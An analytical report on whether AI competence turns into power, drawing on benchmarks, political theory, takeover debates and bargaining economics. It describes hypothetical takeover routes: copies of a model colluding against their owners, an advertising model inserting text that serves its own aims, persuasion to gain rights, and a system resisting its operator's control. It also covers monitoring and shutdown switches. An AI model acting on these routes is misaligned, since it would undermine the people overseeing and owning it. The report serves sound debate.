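# Does competence at tasks bring economic and political power?

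## What competence, power and influence mean

Competence at a task is how well a person, an animal or a machine performs it. Power is, roughly, the capacity to bring about what one wants, often by getting other people to act differently. Many warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that competence leads to power, so that systems that outperform people at cognitive work would come to rule them. Some cite the position of humans over other species as a precedent. Economists, political scientists, historians and students of animal behaviour have studied parts of the link between competence and power, mostly without AI in mind.

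AI systems now do better than most people at many tasks that researchers can measure, yet no AI system owns a company or has a vote. Competence therefore does not seem to bring power automatically. The systems may gain power later, this sort of skill may not bring power, or it may already have given power to someone other than the systems.

### What current systems can do

AI models have improved very fast at mathematics. Around 2021, OpenAI gave the same grade-school math test to one of its models and to children aged nine to twelve. The model scored 55% and the children 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 open research problems, many of which experts had failed to solve for decades. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model solved roughly 9% of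 them, and only 127 of the solutions came with a proof that a computer can check, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that three of the 722 manuscripts have since been withdrawn, all from the group without such proofs.

Later that month OpenAI said that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company is holding back the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge the claim, but whatever the proof is worth, people rather than the model control its release.

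For software, the usual yardstick comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the "50% time horizon": the time that people typically need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on each task, records how often the model succeeds, fits a curve to the results and reads off the task length at which success falls to 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the series in plain figures:

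| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure has a wide confidence interval, 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR little evidence for an upper bound.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on some capabilities is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but judgment lags behind coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring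 philosophical arguments.

Researchers disagree about how far the time horizon carries over to ordinary work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated it from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the original set of tasks, in which a computer scores every answer, mistakes rarely have consequences, and no task involves dealing with other agents. METR lists these limitations too. The absence of other agents matters most for this report, because anyone who holds power over others has to deal with them.

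OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also supports this with figures from inside the company. The estimated success rate of its AI agents (systems that take actions in several steps with tools) on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the software that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data of this kind that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He seems right about current ability, because failing more than half of such tasks is hard to reconcile with a 12-hour benchmark horizon from February, even allowing for different tasks and methods. But success also doubled in seven months, so the gap is poor evidence of how far the skill will improve.

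### Competence without power built in

Task competence is how well a person, animal or system performs a defined task. It is narrow if it covers few tasks and broad if it covers many. AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go, is clearly narrow. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that its model of the world covers only the Go board. Current language models are far broader, though their competence is uneven.

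Some definitions of competence settle the question without evidence. If "intelligence" means success at achieving one's objectives, for example, then more intelligence is more power by definition. Carlsmith avoids this by using "intelligence" to mean abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, regardless of what they achieve.

He says a system has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion. This definition suits his purpose of singling out systems whose pursuit of power would be worth worrying about. But because he chose the tasks for the power they bring, nobody can cite such systems as evidence that competence brings power. He also grants that the list can change dramatically as society and technology change, and whether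 proving theorems belongs on it in 2026 is an open empirical question.

### Power-to, power-over and influence

Power-to is the capacity to bring about outcomes one aims at. Carlsmith similarly describes power as the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. Money is the standard example. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that they will pursue it. The second claim is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the others for one.

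Power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. The definition goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they were going to do so anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic aside does. Dahl made the idea measurable. If *w* is something A does and *x* is a response by B, the amount of A's power over B is

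$$M = P(x \mid w) - P(x \mid \text{not } w)$$

Dahl gives the example of a student who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. The professor threatens to fail him if he doesn't read it, and the chance rises to 99%. The professor's power over the student's reading is the difference, 0.98. A polite request that leaves the chance at 1% shows no power.

Dahl also distinguishes the base of power (the resources somebody could use) from the means of using those resources and from the scope of power (the responses it can produce). The base has no effect until somebody uses it. Competence is part of the base, as are money and office, so a test score or a time horizon is at most evidence about the base. A list of resources measures power only to the extent that it predicts how other people will respond.

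Influence is the broadest of these terms and covers any effect on what other people, firms or governments decide. Dahl uses "influence" and "power" interchangeably, but the distinction is useful for AI. After OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, 28 Fields Medal winners published a letter criticising how AI companies treat mathematics. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it, Hindustan Times reports. The model's work influenced what these people did, but it would be odd to say that the model had power over them.

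### Three ways for people to lose power

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) shows in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that whether people lose power when AI systems gain it depends on which kind of power one means. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power-to, the ability to achieve things, and so do the patients. Power-over, by contrast, is always held over somebody. The argument that AI will gain power and humans will therefore lose it switches from one sense to the other. It needs a further step, for example that the systems will use their power-to to control people, or will take resources that people need.

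Bales then distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment. The illustrations here are hypothetical.

- Domination is subjection to illegitimate power-over. A system that runs a city's electricity grid could dominate the council by threatening to switch it off.
- Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life. Systems might buy up so much land and energy that many families could no longer afford food and shelter.
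- Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's say in where civilisation goes. People might live in comfort while AI systems settled every law and budget.

Power-over alone is not enough for domination. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who has power over the players but directs them with their consent and for their good. Disenfranchisement in Bales's sense concerns humanity as a whole, so a dictator who used AI to rule everyone would not cause it, because a human would still be deciding.

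### The system, its owner and its users

The dictator's case shows why "AI gains influence" is an incomplete statement. Suppose an investment fund runs a program that trades shares better than any human trader. The program has the competence, but the fund gets the profits. The program cannot own any of them because it has no legal standing (the ability in law to own property, make contracts, sue or hold office). The fund's owners can use the money to hire people, buy rivals or lobby a government. If the fund also rents out the program, the customers benefit too.

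Users can gain a good deal of power-to this way. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician in London, used an OpenAI model to do routine work in a day that would once have taken him weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). He compares his new role to a conductor's.

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) offers a rough test for when a system itself holds power. It must be able to substantially affect somebody, it must have been able to act otherwise, and no other agent can have effective control over it. A trading program that the fund can rewrite or stop fails the last condition. The answer would be less clear if nobody at the fund understood the program's trades any longer and stopping it would ruin the business. Lazar already regards chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases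 of systems that exercise power over their users.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They base this on what the systems do, such as screening job applicants and deciding on loans with little human involvement, and make no claim about consciousness. But a bank could let a program decide every loan and still be able to replace it tomorrow. Lazar assigns the power in such allocations to the organisation that uses the system, which looks correct on his own test. The examples show that a great deal of influence now passes through AI systems, but whether the systems themselves hold any of it depends on who can still change or stop them.

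Whether competence brings power also depends on the system's goal. Bales contrasts a trading system that aims to advise on one trade within the next minute with one that aims to make money without limit. The adviser has little use for power of its own, but the other system might have a reason to resist control by the fund that runs it, if it were capable enough to plan to do so.

### Five routes from competence to influence

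Competence could turn into influence along at least five routes, and each of them can favour the system, its owner or its users.

- Payment: somebody pays for the work, and the earnings buy other things. How much they buy depends partly on bargaining power, the share of a joint gain that a party can secure because the others cannot do without it.
- Delegation: people hand a decision or a role to a system because it seems better, faster or cheaper. Dahl has a human parallel, a company president whose every new policy turns out to have come from the head of sales.
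- Persuasion: a system changes what people believe or want, and they then decide differently.
- Access taken without permission: a system breaks into accounts or computers and gains resources that nobody gave it.
- Replacement of people: AI takes over the roles that gave people influence, such as jobs in which they could strike. People could lose their say in this way without any seizure of power, a process that writers on AI call gradual disempowerment.

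Different kinds of evidence bear on these routes. Philosophical argument can identify the premises needed to get from competence to power, and economic theory can explain when a skill is highly paid. Animal studies test whether more skilled individuals or species dominate without laws or markets, while data on people show how well measured ability predicts income and political office in societies that have both. The history of technology suggests how long such changes take and who gains, and the history of conquest provides the closest human cases of a small group taking control of a large one. Experiments with AI can isolate cause and effect, though mostly with small stakes and over short periods. Records of AI in use are more direct evidence, but they cover only a few years, and the systems keep changing.

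## Arguments that intelligence brings power, and arguments that it does not

The usual argument that AI will gain power starts from the fact that humans are the most intelligent species on Earth and have the most control over it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described how humans gained that control in *The Power of Intelligence* (2007). The ancestors of humans had no claws, armour or venom, and their fingers were too weak to break a tree. An observer at the time would hardly have expected their descendants to set off nuclear explosions and edit DNA. Yudkowsky attributes these achievements entirely to the brain.

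The computer scientist Stuart Russell looks at the same history from the gorillas' side. Their ancestors and ours diverged about ten million years ago, and their future now depends on what humans choose. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Stuart Russell*, he calls this the gorilla problem and asks why people would be any better off than gorillas once they had built machines much more intelligent than themselves. Humans can endanger gorillas without disliking them, simply by pursuing aims that leave them out. Russell also asks, as The Next Web reports, whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy among such machines. People who lost their supremacy might still keep their autonomy and run their own lives.

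### The argument in premises

In roughly the terms its defenders use, the argument goes like this:

1. Humans came to control other species through intelligence. They had no advantage in teeth, armour or poison.
2. Intelligence is a general ability to find a way to a goal. It cured smallpox, built aeroplanes and cultivated wheat, and it covers social skill as well as book learning.
3. Whoever has enough of this ability can get the resources they start without. The first humans had no money, guns or tools, and they invented them.
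4. People can build machines that have far more of this ability than they do.
5. Those machines will pursue aims in which human welfare does not count for enough.
6. The machines will therefore end up in control, and the human future will depend on their choices.

Yudkowsky gives the account of the past, and Russell raises the worry about the future. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts much of the argument, but her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" means existential risk) describes two ways AI systems could take control. They might do it rapidly, through extraordinary skill at designing technology or at scheming, perhaps after a cycle in which AI keeps improving AI. Or they might do it gradually, because money and other resources flow to whoever is more intelligent.

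Only some of this requires broad ability. Carlsmith's list of skills that bring power (research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion) helps show where a single skill would be enough.

| What the system does | Skill it needs | Is that skill enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into accounts or computers | Hacking | Enough to get in. Hiding and using the gains takes planning. |
| Earns money | Any work that sells | Enough to earn. The owner normally keeps the earnings. |
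| Wins somebody's help | Persuasion | Enough for one decision. A lasting alliance also takes judgement and a record of keeping promises. |
| Designs a decisive weapon | Research and engineering | Enough for a design. People or other machines must still build it. |
| Keeps control against opponents | Strategy and most of the above | No. |

A program with one outstanding skill would mostly give power to whoever decides how to use it. To gain power itself, the system would also have to choose its own targets, use what it gains and deal with resistance. The argument that intelligence brings power assumes that the system can do all of this, which requires broad intelligence.

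### What counts as intelligence

Yudkowsky uses the word "intelligence" broadly enough to include charisma. He complains that people who think success takes more than intelligence talk "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". His model of an intelligent being is an ordinary human, not the stereotypical chess grandmaster who can't get a date.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling somebody that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel accepts the criticism. He had in effect defined intelligence as power, and by that definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Carlsmith avoids this problem by naming particular abilities.

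If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the claim that it brings power can be tested, and Patel thinks it does badly. He says the most powerful people are not the best abstract thinkers, and he suspects, without giving figures, that extreme power correlates even less with this sort of intelligence than with height. He also notes that AI models are improving because companies train them on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at such tasks is not strongly correlated with power.

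His point about rulers proves less than it seems to, because a trait can matter a good deal without reaching its maximum in the people at the top. A made-up example shows why. Let power and intelligence both follow a normal curve, with a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$ between them. If somebody's power lies $z$ standard deviations above the average, their expected intelligence, also in standard deviations above the average, is

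$$E[\text{intelligence} \mid \text{power} = z] = \rho z$$

The most powerful person in a million is about 4.9 standard deviations above average in power. If the correlation between intelligence and power is 0.3, their expected intelligence is 0.3 × 4.9, or about 1.5 standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of roughly 122. About 70,000 of the million would be more intelligent than their ruler, even if intelligence had helped the ruler rise. By the same formula, the most intelligent person in the million would be only moderately powerful. Real power is much more unequal than a normal curve allows, but the ranking would look similar.

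So the absence of geniuses from high office is compatible with the claim that intelligence helps, but it counts against the idea that intelligence outweighs everything else, at least over the range found in people. Defenders of that idea can answer that this range is tiny compared with the gap between people and a future machine. Grace doubts that the human range is so small. She reports that the best and worst chess players differ by about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale, while an amateur may be 400 to 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not reach the world champion's level until 1997. The figure for random play is, as she admits, a guess from an internet forum, and chess is a single narrow task. Still, it seems too quick to dismiss all evidence about people because they are supposedly nearly identical in ability.

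### One mind or many

Yudkowsky's and Russell's examples are about species. A lone human in a forest does not rule the gorillas there, and Grace builds her main objection on this difference. She imagines Alice, a genius of the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American of the twenty-first century. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water. Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. A lot of intelligence went into Bob's comforts, but very little of it was his. It belonged to Alice and to everyone who lived between them. (Research on cultural accumulation, the build-up of knowledge and tools over generations, supports the general picture.)

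Bob also benefits from coordination on a much larger scale than Alice did. She might have gone to an occasional meeting of several tribes, while he has banks and instant messages. A genius in Bob's time lives roughly as he does.

If Grace is right, a machine as intelligent as one person could do very little by itself. Even a machine twice as intelligent as anybody alive would only earn a larger share of the technology that everyone can already buy, not technology that is twice as good. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century, worked on it. She thinks people who expect a somewhat superhuman machine to invent decisive weapons alone are comparing it with one person when they should compare it with a society.

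Patel makes a similar distinction between individuals and groups. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but a Britain with many people like him built a global empire. Patel also says a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does, whereas a person's IQ predicts income only modestly. The national correlation is weak evidence about causes, because rich countries also have better schools and health care, which raise test scores. Trevithick's case is better evidence for Patel's point, because it shows that an inventor can miss out completely on the power an invention gives to others.

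One objection is that an AI model is in Bob's position, not Alice's, because it has read much of what people have written. Grace grants this, and guesses that AI systems will easily outdo people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. They may miss some knowledge that people pick up by copying customs or by working in a factory that embodies decades of unwritten know-how, but she expects AI to acquire most of that too if people give it the same opportunities. Her point about the source of human success still stands, but these concessions remove most of the reassurance a reader might take from it.

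AI systems also don't have to work alone. In a reply to Patel's essay, a reader points out that only the available computing power limits the number of copies of a model. Thousands of near-identical copies could work towards the same goals in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even notice. Patel's own distinction strengthens this reply, because if groups hold power, many copies of one system could hold it as a group.

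The power that copies of an AI system bring depends on what the copies do. A thousand copies answering questions for a thousand different customers are not working towards a common goal, however alike they are. Somebody also owns the computers, pays for the electricity and decides how many copies run. At first, then, running many copies adds to the owner's power, and it adds to the system's own power only if the copies pursue aims that the owner did not give them. Grace adds that the total amount of thinking matters, since AI systems that together slightly surpassed von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations probably could.

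### What people grant and what they withhold

Bob's comforts come from his place in society as well as from society's knowledge. His power would be very different if he had no job or no citizenship, or if he were president. Grace argues that AI systems would also depend on people's decisions, and that people may decide to give them little. A company doesn't need to pay a model to make it work, so the earnings stay with the owner, as they do with the investment fund's trading program. Grace gives one exception, a model that writes advertisements, which could slip in a little text that serves its own aims while still doing the job.

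Patel makes a similar argument about politics. He argues that games such as Go and Diplomacy, which reward strategic reasoning, give people a false picture of how power works. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, and a smarter person or AI would not gain his office without their votes. Patel still expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by running better businesses, and he thinks this more likely than one AI outwitting humanity. The firms' owners would then hold the power at first.

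People often win authority by persuading others, though. Grace sketches a future in which AI systems have no property or votes and most people distrust them, but nobody can stop them from talking. They might then talk people into giving them more, so a persuasive enough system could partly overcome its lack of rights.

AI's power also depends on whether distrust keeps people from using it. In theory, an employer who can't check a system's goals has reason to prefer a person, even if the system would have done the work just as well. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the least cautious users determine how fast AI is adopted. In July 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. Its owners took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people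 kept asking it questions. The essay also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to change society slowly, warn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) against relying on such figures for AI use. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. These numbers are old, but they show that people can use a system without delegating decisions to it, and only delegation gives away their influence.

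Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, object that Grace mostly discusses machines slightly more capable than the best human. They argue that people will keep building more capable systems, which will at some point be able to overpower humanity, whatever the first ones could do. Competition helps drive this. If one party wins elections with an AI that places advertisements well, the other party needs an AI that can beat it, so the task gets harder each time.

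This reply concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that moderately superhuman systems may lack the means to take power, and it depends entirely on a later threshold of capability. That threshold also rises, because people will learn from the earlier systems and can use some AI to monitor other AI. A modern army could easily defeat a medieval one, but no single modern soldier can conquer a country, because every other army has modern weapons too. The main disagreement is whether AI attack will outpace AI-assisted defence, which the definition of intelligence does not settle.

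Grace uses two imaginary people, Charlotte and David, to distinguish two claims. The first is that whoever has more control today will have an even larger share tomorrow. The second is that Charlotte will gain on David because she is more intelligent, although he starts with more money, allies and standing. Arguments for AI takeover need the claim about intelligence. If the claim about control is also true, it favours humans, who hold nearly everything at the start.

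### How much better than people a machine could be

Greater intelligence helps only at tasks with room for improvement, which Grace calls headroom. No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses. Forks are already about 95% as good as they could be, so even a brilliant designer could improve them little. Weather is chaotic, which limits how far ahead anybody can forecast it. She expects a lot of headroom in tasks limited by thinking time, and in those where people use clumsy methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators.

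Narayanan and Kapoor take this further in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They think that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where machines far outperform people, and that in many others chance limits performance and people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

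Many tests of persuasion measure only whether people believe a claim after a conversation with a model, which requires no sacrifice from them. In others, they can donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we can learn little from such tests about whether a model could talk somebody into a dangerous act. That seems fair, but a system could gain plenty of influence without persuading anybody to act against their self-interest. A voter can switch candidates without sacrificing anything, and an official may gain from taking good advice.

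The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. It cites the history of forecasting, where what seemed to be the best possible performance was surpassed twice. In 1980, anyone looking for the best forecaster would have chosen a professional pundit. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began to study forecasting statistically around 1985, identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better. Around 2015, the forecasting site Metaculus developed ways of weighting many predictions that beat individual forecasters.

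Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they never meant a fixed ceiling on forecasting accuracy. Better polls and training raise it, and better AI will improve the performance of the people who use it. They argue that forecasting needs fairly little computation, so a trained team with simple tools can use nearly all the information in the data. This makes their prediction more plausible but also harder to refute, because every advance in AI also helps the human forecasters. A fair test would compare a model alone with people using the same model, to see whether the people add any accuracy.

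Jenner and Treutlein's argument requires only that AI can become better at taking over the world than people are at defending it, even if other things, such as forks, have no room for improvement. They are right that examples of easy tasks don't refute this. Power over others is competitive, so a small lead over an opponent may decide the outcome. Grace counters that leads tend to cancel out once both sides have the same tools. For example, brilliant AI prosecutors would face brilliant AI defenders, and the courts would convict much as before.

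### People with tools

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that comparing human and machine intelligence is a mistake. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet knowledge and tools have enabled them to change the planet's climate. AI is another tool in their view, so the right comparison is between AI and people who have AI.

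Their definition describes power-to, the ability to change one's environment. It fits their claim about human history well but leaves out how some people use tools to control others. If a few people own the machines, a country may become far more able to change its environment while most of its citizens lose political influence.

The distinction between capability and power is still useful because it divides the usual fear into two steps. More capable systems must first acquire power, and that power must then lead to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor say that believers in superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step and therefore try to give the systems good aims. They would instead prevent the first step by limiting each program to the access its job requires, monitoring what it does and installing switches that stop it when something goes wrong. For the few tasks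 that need superhuman speed, such as parts of running a nuclear reactor, engineers already build narrow automatic tools and leave people in charge of the overall system.

Grace made a related argument in 2022, that an AI artist would have been vastly faster than a human artist of 2015 but hardly faster than one of late 2022 with an image generator. She also lists reasons why a system that acts by itself might still have an advantage over a person with tools. An equivalent tool may not exist, and a system that knows the final goal can fit each step to it. Using one's own abilities is also smoother than picking up a tool, although that matters mainly for small, quick tasks.

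Chess exposes a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They concede that a person teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. The team is as strong as the program, and the person still owns the computer, but the program chooses every move. If people made important decisions in business or government this way, "people with AI" would be as capable as AI, but the AI would be making the decisions. Their argument holds only where people still contribute something, or can at least overrule the AI without losing too much.

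The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and restricted access help while AI is near the human level, but doubts that they will work for long after that. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password protects you against ordinary criminals, but nothing protects you against the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. It is better not to have an enemy like that in the first place. The analogy works only if AI systems become that capable and turn hostile, so it restates the disagreement about future ability more than it resolves it.

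### Agents or social technologies

Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the idea of large models as rival minds, calling it a category error to see them as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare the models to libraries and languages, and above all to markets and bureaucracies. A price summarizes many facts about supply and demand in one number, and a census summarizes a population. A language model likewise produces a usable summary of an enormous body of text. Someone who consults the model is dealing indirectly with the people who wrote that text.

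On this view, AI reorganises relations among people, and the main question is which people it favours. Farrell and Shalizi stress that every such summary leaves things out. A model that does well on average may do badly for small groups who seldom appear in its data, and it may give no sign of this.

It seems right that a model can write fluently without having ambitions. But companies now build AI agents to get results. Jenner and Treutlein call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, whatever goes on inside it. They apply the same definition to a person and an AI working together. An agent can meet this definition without any motives of its own, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room at 20 degrees.

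The comparison with markets is also only partly reassuring. Farrell and Shalizi themselves say that markets and bureaucracies, which have no intentions, have often seemed monstrous to the people they harm. A financial crisis can ruin millions without anyone intending it, and no single person can stop it. If AI became a social technology on that scale, the gorilla problem would be a poor guide because it involves a rival species, but gradual disempowerment would remain possible.

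### What would settle the disagreement

These objections do not refute the claim that broad ability helps to gain power, other things being equal, and Grace accepts it. But the success of the human species does not show that one very clever machine would succeed, because humans succeeded through numbers, time and shared knowledge. The argument that AI systems would gain power therefore depends on their having those advantages too, and on the gains going to the systems rather than their owners. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

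What remains turns on facts that people can, at least in principle, observe:

- Do copies of a model act together against their owners' instructions? If copies working for rival firms shared secrets or protected one another, large numbers would be a source of power for the AI. If each copy keeps to its own task, large numbers strengthen the firms.
- Do people improve on the AI's decisions in work such as negotiation and strategy? Where they don't, competition will push them to defer, as it does in chess.
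- Can an organisation still remove a system once it depends on it? The limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on lie outside the AI, in law and access rights and in the need for somebody's approval. They fail if using them costs too much.
- How fast does ability grow once AI does most of the work of improving AI? Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even self-improving systems would still run into those outside limits. In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, however, they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement.

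## Economic theory: when a skill gives bargaining power, and when it takes it from others

If an AI system needs other people's electricity, data or signatures, those people can refuse to supply them. Economists treat this as a bargaining problem, in which the best worker often isn't the one who gains most. The value of a skill to a project can differ greatly from what its holder gets for it. A skilled slave in an Athenian workshop could earn his owner a good income and keep little of it. A surgeon needs an operating theatre, and whoever controls the theatre can ask for part of the fee. A craftsman who owns his tools and controls his own time will still earn little if a hundred neighbours can do the same job.

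### Dividing a gain of 100

Suppose a project is worth 100 with both a licence and an expert, and nothing if either is missing. One person holds the licence, and any one of *m* experts can do the work.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is one way to divide the 100. If the parties enter a room one at a time, in random order, each gets credit for whatever it adds to the amount that those in the room can earn together. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, so it measures how much the others need that party.

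With one expert there are two orders. Whoever comes second completes the project and gets credit for all 100, so each side averages 50. With two experts, A and B, there are six orders. The licence-holder completes the project in the four orders where at least one expert is already in the room. Each expert completes it in one order, when the licence-holder comes first and that expert second. The licence-holder therefore gets four sixths of the 100, or 66.7, and each expert gets 16.7.

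The reasoning works for any number of experts. The licence-holder adds nothing only by coming first, which has probability 1/(m+1). An expert adds 100 only by coming second, right after the licence-holder, which has probability 1/(m(m+1)). This gives

$$\text{licence-holder} = \frac{100m}{m+1}, \qquad \text{each expert} = \frac{100}{m(m+1)}$$

| Number of experts (m) | Licence-holder | Each expert | Each expert if all bargain as one |
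|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 25 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 0.9 | 5 |

In the last column, the experts have formed a union with a single negotiator. This leaves only two parties again, so the union gets 50 and shares it among its members.

Increasing the number of experts from one to ten cuts each expert's reward from 50 to less than 1, even though each is just as skilled and the project still fails without an expert. Experimenters have seen something similar in groups of monkeys. The licence-holder needs no skill.

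If anything, the Shapley value overstates what the experts would get. When A asks for 10, B can offer to do the work for 9, since B would otherwise get nothing. They keep undercutting each other until the price falls to what an expert could earn elsewhere. If that is nothing, the licence-holder gets nearly the whole 100 even with only two experts.

### Copies of a model

An extraordinarily competent AI model can have almost no bargaining power if it is easy to copy. Once a company has trained a model, it can copy it for the price of the computers it runs on, so there can be thousands of interchangeable experts, each perhaps better than any human. If a thousand copies bargained separately, each would get about 0.0001 of the 100.

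Who gets the rest of the gain depends on who controls the copies. If several companies rent out equally good models, they undercut each other, and the customer with the licence keeps most of the gain. If one company owns every copy, it bargains as a single party and can ask for 50. The copies get nothing in either case. Christiano points out in *Machine intelligence and capital* that machines, unlike people, can belong to whoever produced them. Employers have to share the gain with a talented employee because the employee can resign and take the skill along.

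To gain anything, the copies would have to act as a union for themselves and refuse to work until they got what they wanted. They would also need a way to keep and use what they gained, and an owner who could not just retrain or replace them. Changes in the law could meet some of these conditions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses an arrangement in which AI agents act through companies, called A-corps, that have human owners. If an agent's goals diverged from the owner's, the owner would have little reason to let it spend the company's assets on those goals. So even an agent that ran its own company would have only as much control as the owner allowed.

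A company with a unique model may also have to share its gain with suppliers. Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, gives examples of such suppliers in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). When he wrote, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made 92% of the world's advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML made all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Suppose a project needs the model's owner, TSMC, ASML and an electricity company, and none of them has a substitute. Each is the last to join in a quarter of the possible orders, so each gets a quarter of the gain. A better model would increase the total, but the owner's share would still be a quarter.

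Bargaining power can also change after the parties have made a deal. Carvalho describes a firm that cuts its staff and rebuilds its operations around AI. Before the change, the firm could choose among, say, ten suppliers and workers, so none of them could ask for much. Afterwards, going back would be very expensive, so the firm depends on its AI supplier, which can raise the price and take a large part of the profit. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In the example, the supplier's share would rise from 0.9 to 50 without any improvement in the model.

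Carvalho adds that if a few American companies supplied most of the world's cognitive labour and acted together, they could do this to whole countries by withdrawing their systems, as a union withdraws workers in a national strike. A government that changed its policy to prevent a withdrawal would be subject to the companies' power-over, in Dahl's sense.

All this assumes that rivals cannot catch up. Carvalho thought this less certain after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model in January 2025. If anyone can run advanced AI, its developers have little to withhold. Profits may then go to companies that build products on top of the models, much as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than the makers of its equipment did. That would change how firms and customers share the gains, but the models would still receive none.

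### Bottlenecks and the people who control them

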